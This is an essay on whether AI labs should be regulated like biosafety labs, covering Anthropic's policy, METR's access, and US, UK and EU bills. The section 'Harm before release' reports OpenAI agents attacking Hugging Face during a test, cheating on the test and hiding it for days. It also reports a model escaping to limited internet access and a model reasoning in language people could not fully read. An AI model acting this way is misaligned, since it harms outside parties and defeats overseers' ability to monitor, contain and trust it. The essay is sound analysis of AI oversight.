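METR has since gained better access. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff would be able to use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team, and that it would have no veto over their risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). But Anthropic can still redact confidential information. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other AI developers.

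METR could still publish an unwelcome conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the risk from the July models was low but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, although it based that decision on future models.

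### The argument over voluntary levels

Companies can write rules faster than legislatures can. Anthropic published its policy when Blumenthal and Hawley still had only an outline for licensing. Companies also know their models best and can replace a test when it stops being useful. Amodei argues that a company with good safety practices puts pressure on others to adopt them, because recruits and customers notice. OpenAI published its framework three months after Anthropic, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, which fits his argument. But Anthropic had taken the basic idea from ARC Evals, and governments were also asking for such policies. Amodei now wants legislation that would require some of the same practices, including having outside evaluators work inside companies.

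Critics mainly object that companies judge their own compliance. After the policy's first year, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late, left out some basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities, and failed to design some tests with the sixfold safety margin. It judged that none of this had created much risk. It then doubled the time allowed between tests and dropped the fixed margin. Each change may have been sensible, but Anthropic itself had found the breaches, judged their seriousness and rewritten the rules.

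Outside evaluators do not fully solve this problem. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can take away whatever authority it has. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some employees of AI labs. Cotra (2026) raises a more basic difficulty in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Companies rarely make standardised safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI. Both problems would also hinder an inspector with full legal powers.

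GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* partly defends the 2026 rewrite. It argues that admitting constraints is better than keeping promises a company will not follow, and that the new risk reports make Anthropic more transparent. But it warns that other companies may use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Biosafety rules are sometimes loosened too, as they were for *Brucella* in 2025, but a laboratory working with the bacteria could not have made that change itself.

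## Have lawmakers since taken up the biosafety model, and does it suit AI?

Since October 2023, no sitting politician in the United States, Britain or the EU seems to have called for regulating AI labs like biosafety labs. English-language news coverage has no example, though reporters could easily have missed a remark in a committee or a late debate. Politicians have proposed laws that contain parts of the biosafety model under other names. In September 2026, legislators in Washington and London went further and proposed banning the most ambitious AI research.

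### What politicians compared AI with

The nearest match to the forecast came from Joe Borelli, a former Republican minority leader of the New York City Council who had already left office. In a Washington Examiner article, *On AI, let's not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (2026), he called AI development "eerily similar" to gain-of-function research and said AI had already had its own "lab leaks". He wanted the government to make companies report incidents, and to expand an executive order on cyber threats so that it also covered AI systems that companies use only internally. If a serving politician had written this three years earlier, it might have satisfied a loose reading of the forecast.

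Serving politicians have mostly compared AI with nuclear weapons and consumer products rather than biosafety labs. On 26 October 2023, two weeks after the forecast window closed, Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted a warning by AI experts that ranked AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but said his government would not rush to regulate. Senator Bernie Sanders (2026), an independent from Vermont, asked three AI companies in August to pause development and quoted the head of the CIA, who had called AI models "akin to digital nuclear weapons". The Labour MP Alex Sobel said superintelligent AI could "rival a nuclear strike", according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, models his bill to require an off switch on car crash tests, according to his office's *AI kill switch bill*.

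Lawmakers mention biology to convey how dangerous AI could be, rather than as a model for regulating it. In Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, an MP cites warnings that AI could pose risks "on a par with nuclear or biological threats" and asks a minister for enforceable international standards. In Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026), Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, used a laboratory term when she spoke of an OpenAI model "escaping containment", but she did not go on to recommend laboratory rules.

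American politics may partly explain lawmakers' reluctance to take up the biosafety model. Since the Covid-19 pandemic, many Republicans have treated the oversight of virology as a scandal, and Borelli used it as an example of what to avoid. A senator who wants votes from both parties has little reason to present it as a model for AI.

### Laws about information

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, mostly requires companies to disclose information. It took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report on each new model, and send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or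 24 hours if it puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. No official decides whether a framework is good enough, and a company can start training without asking for permission.

The law's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, had earlier proposed a bill closer to biosafety regulation. SB 1047 would have required developers, before they began training a model, to have security, a safety plan and a way to shut the model down completely. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Newsom vetoed it a month later.

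The EU's AI Act combines reporting with duties to make models safer. Since August 2025 it has imposed extra obligations on companies that make general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that normally includes any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware from attack, but it doesn't need a licence. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that break these rules and demand access to their models. Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice also agree to define tiers of risk and check the backgrounds of staff who can reach unreleased weights.

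### Proposals about permission

In April 2024 four senators, Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King, proposed federal oversight of the hardware, development and deployment of future frontier models. The plan covers only biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats, according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Reed's office. Developers would notify the government before a training run, protect the model from theft and obtain a licence before release. The licences would have tiers, so a company could publish the weights of a low-risk model but might have to restrict a riskier one to vetted customers.

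Of anything in the congressional proposals, these tiers most resemble biosafety levels, but they control who may use a finished model rather than how researchers handle a hazard in the lab, as biosafety levels do for microbes. In December 2024, the four senators and a Democratic colleague, Maggie Hassan, introduced a related bill, which expired about two weeks later when that Congress ended.

Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licences in 2023, left them out of U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Under their bill, the most powerful models would be tested by the Department of Energy, which looks after America's nuclear weapons. Companies would have to hand over code, weights and training data on request, according to PolicySoup's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. They could not release a model without taking part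 in the testing programme, and LegisLetter's *S. 2938* gives the minimum fine as $1 million a day.

The bill doesn't require models to pass the tests, so a company that cooperated could release a model that did badly on them. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) notes that the department would get no formal power to regulate developers, but calls the arrangement "a de facto regulatory scheme" because of the compulsory disclosure and the fines. The department would also recommend ways to contain dangerous models and send Congress a plan for permanent oversight.

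The bill's sponsors were still asking for a vote a year after introducing it. In September they wrote to congressional leaders that "industry-led evaluations are not enough", Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. The bill had gone to the Senate Commerce Committee, whose chairman, Ted Cruz, was working on different legislation with the Senate majority leader, according to Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against smothering innovation, and President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax.

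### Proposals for a ban

On 3 September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence to include any system that matches human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks". AGI labs are trying to build such a system, so the bill would ban their main project rather than regulate it. The agency would monitor frontier models at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years.

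Five days later, Sobel presented a British bill drafted by ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would ban systems able to overpower or evade the armed forces, the police and other authorities. Developers would also have to filter training data and avoid rewarding skills such as hacking and manipulation. Suppliers of computing power would have to record who used it, how much they used and, where known, why. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills from individual MPs very rarely become law. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that ministers would not support the bill but were considering narrower measures.

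Inspectors could enter offices and test a model without letting the company watch or keep the results, so that it couldn't prepare the model for the next test. Companies that reported accidents could be protected from prosecution if they had taken the required precautions. These ideas would be useful to a biosafety-style regulator too, but the draft's name for the visits, "challenge inspections", comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention. Sanders and Casar likewise compare their penalties to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Weapons law is meant to stop people from making something, whereas biosafety law lets scientists work with dangerous organisms under controlled conditions.

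| Measure | Graded levels | Containment during the work | Prior authorisation | Vetting of staff | Inspection and incident reporting | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romney and colleagues, 2024 | Tiered licences for release | Security against theft | Notice before training; licence before release | None | Evaluation before release | Related bill expired |
| Hawley and Blumenthal, 2025 | One threshold | Recommendations only | Compulsory testing before release, but no pass mark | None | Government tests | Awaiting a vote in September 2026 |
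| California's SB 53 | Thresholds for computing power and revenue | The company's own published plan | None | None | Incident reports; no routine inspection | In force |
| EU systemic-risk rules | One threshold; tiers in the voluntary code | Cybersecurity and risk reduction | Notice only | Voluntary code only | Incident reports; access on demand | In force |
| Sanders and Casar, 2026 | Ban above one line, pause below it | Monitoring at every stage | Pause until review rules exist | Not specified | Monitoring; reporting not specified | Announced in September 2026 |
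| Sobel's bill, 2026 (ControlAI draft) | Ban, plus precautions in proportion to risk | Limits on training; emergency orders | None; ban instead | None | Inspections and protected self-reporting | Presented; no government support |

None of the six would have an outside authority vet the staff who handle dangerous models. The 2024 framework includes the most elements of the biosafety model, but the two measures in force, SB 53 and the EU rules, let a company train a model without permission.

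### Harm before release

In July 2026, OpenAI agents running on unreleased models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while taking a cybersecurity test. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports testimony by Chris Painter, the president of METR, that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board, and some 700 took part in the attack. They also cheated on the test and spent days trying to hide it. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders).

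Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a coordinated hack lasting several days. The hack is good evidence that serious failures can happen before a company sells anything.

A law that applied only at release would not have covered the test. Lieu defends his bill by saying that lawmakers would let companies build their models freely and require an off switch afterwards. That requirement would have come too late for Hugging Face. *Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023), a study of the US Select Agent Program, had already listed risks during training among the problems for an AI regulator. Rules like that program's would have required OpenAI to show that its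 test environment was secure before using it. They would also have required OpenAI to report the attack immediately, but only after noticing it.

But unlike a virus, an AI agent can look for a way out. Researchers warn in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents improve. Lorica's *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since cut its training systems off from the live internet, added several layers of isolation and used its strongest models to attack those defences. But in September, another internal model exploited a badly configured network and gained limited internet access.

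Containment for AI therefore has to include close monitoring of what the agents are doing, which may become harder. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, told the Senate hearing that one OpenAI model had reasoned partly in language people could not fully understand, and that researchers had no reliable solution. Biosafety is a sound model for when precautions should begin, but a laboratory's precautions, copied exactly, would be too weak for AI.

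### Copying and measuring

Model weights are easier to spread than microbes. A thief with a stolen vial still has to keep the organism alive and grow it, but anyone with a copy of the weights can duplicate them perfectly and send them abroad. Once a company publishes weights, no regulator can recall them. A national containment regime would also do little about a comparable model that a foreign company released openly.

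Biology has a milder version of this problem. In 2002 American scientists announced that they had built poliovirus from its published genetic sequence, using DNA they had ordered by post. The select-agent rules now cover genetic material that can produce certain listed viruses, even if nobody possesses the virus itself. Large AI models also need a lot of specialised hardware to run, which gives regulators something physical to track, as ControlAI's draft proposes. The ease of copying weights makes it more important to secure them before a theft or release, but it also weakens the case for relying on containment alone.

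Measuring danger is a more serious difficulty, because nobody can grade a new model in advance as biologists can grade Ebola. Lorica, who is sceptical of new AI regulation, asks whether a ban on self-improving AI would cover a programmer who uses a coding agent to improve a training system. Under ControlAI's draft, experts would have to settle similar questions by judging whether an improvement in a dangerous skill was "meaningful".

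Defenders can reply that gain-of-function research is a better comparison than Ebola, because scientists who alter a virus cannot be sure what the result will do. But American oversight of that research is still unsettled, which makes it harder to copy. The Heritage Foundation's *Washington Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments* supports a bill to tighten that oversight. The bill passed a Senate committee 11 to 2 and then awaited a vote by the full Senate.

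### Biosafety's own record

Biosafety rules have not prevented serious accidents. In 2014 CDC scientists failed to kill anthrax samples properly and may have exposed dozens of colleagues. In 2015 a private laboratory in Maryland found live anthrax in a supposedly dead sample from Dugway Proving Ground, a US Army site in Utah. Dugway had been sending live anthrax to laboratories across the country and abroad for about a decade.

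Enforcement also has gaps. In 2022 a city official in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose running into a warehouse that was supposed to be empty and found an unlicensed private laboratory. It held about a thousand mice, along with containers labeled with the names of dangerous pathogens.

The virologist Angela Rasmussen (2026), in *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn’t Throw Bioweapons*, thinks her field still compares well with AI. Virologists, she writes, "do not and are not allowed to take catastrophic risks". She retells the year's AI incidents as if they had happened in virology. A virus leaks from "Lab 1" into a competitor's lab, more leaks follow, and the labs promise safety but keep regulating themselves. An imaginary member of the public keeps asking why nobody outside has stepped in.

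Rasmussen is right about the difference in legal duties, at least for listed organisms, but the claim about risk is too confident given what happened at Dugway and Reedley. Biologists also disagree about how much oversight their riskiest work needs. *Reply to Ebright et al* (Rasmussen, Gronvall and colleagues, 2024) responds to other scientists about government oversight of enhanced pathogens. The satire also exaggerates the AI incidents, since a leaked virus can kill people and spread without further human help, while the attack on Hugging Face is not known to have injured anyone.

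The accidents are a good reason not to expect perfect containment from AI companies, but a weaker reason to reject the comparison, because regulators learned from them. After Dugway, for instance, the government tightened its rules on proving that a killed sample is dead. An AI regulator could learn the same way only if companies had to report their failures in enough detail.

### Is the danger worth the cost?

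Mark Honigsbaum, a historian of pandemics, asks in his September 2026 essay *Regulate or die!* whether the warnings about AI are overblown. If they are, licences and vetting could delay useful products and protect large companies from smaller competitors for little benefit. But some of the biosafety model is worth having even if the risk of extinction is tiny. An attack on another company's computers is enough to justify security requirements for training, monitoring of agents and compulsory reports of serious incidents. Lorica supports these measures despite considering an AI catastrophe unlikely and normally preferring to rely on existing laws.

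Competition with China is the other main objection. At the September hearing, Senator Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that the Chinese government, which restricts the internet so heavily, would let AI agents operate unchecked. Ernst's point is a strong argument against a long national pause but a weaker one against containment, which can be compatible with rapid research. OpenAI, for example, paused only some of its training while it strengthened its safeguards in September.

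Hawley asked at the same hearing why companies should not just pay for the damage their systems cause. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, suggested strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, when agents injure people or damage critical infrastructure. This would give companies a reason to take precautions before release without the government having to specify each one. But a company cannot fully compensate the victims of a very large disaster, and a court can act only if someone discovers the harm and traces it to the company. Liability would work better alongside inspections and incident reports than in place of them.
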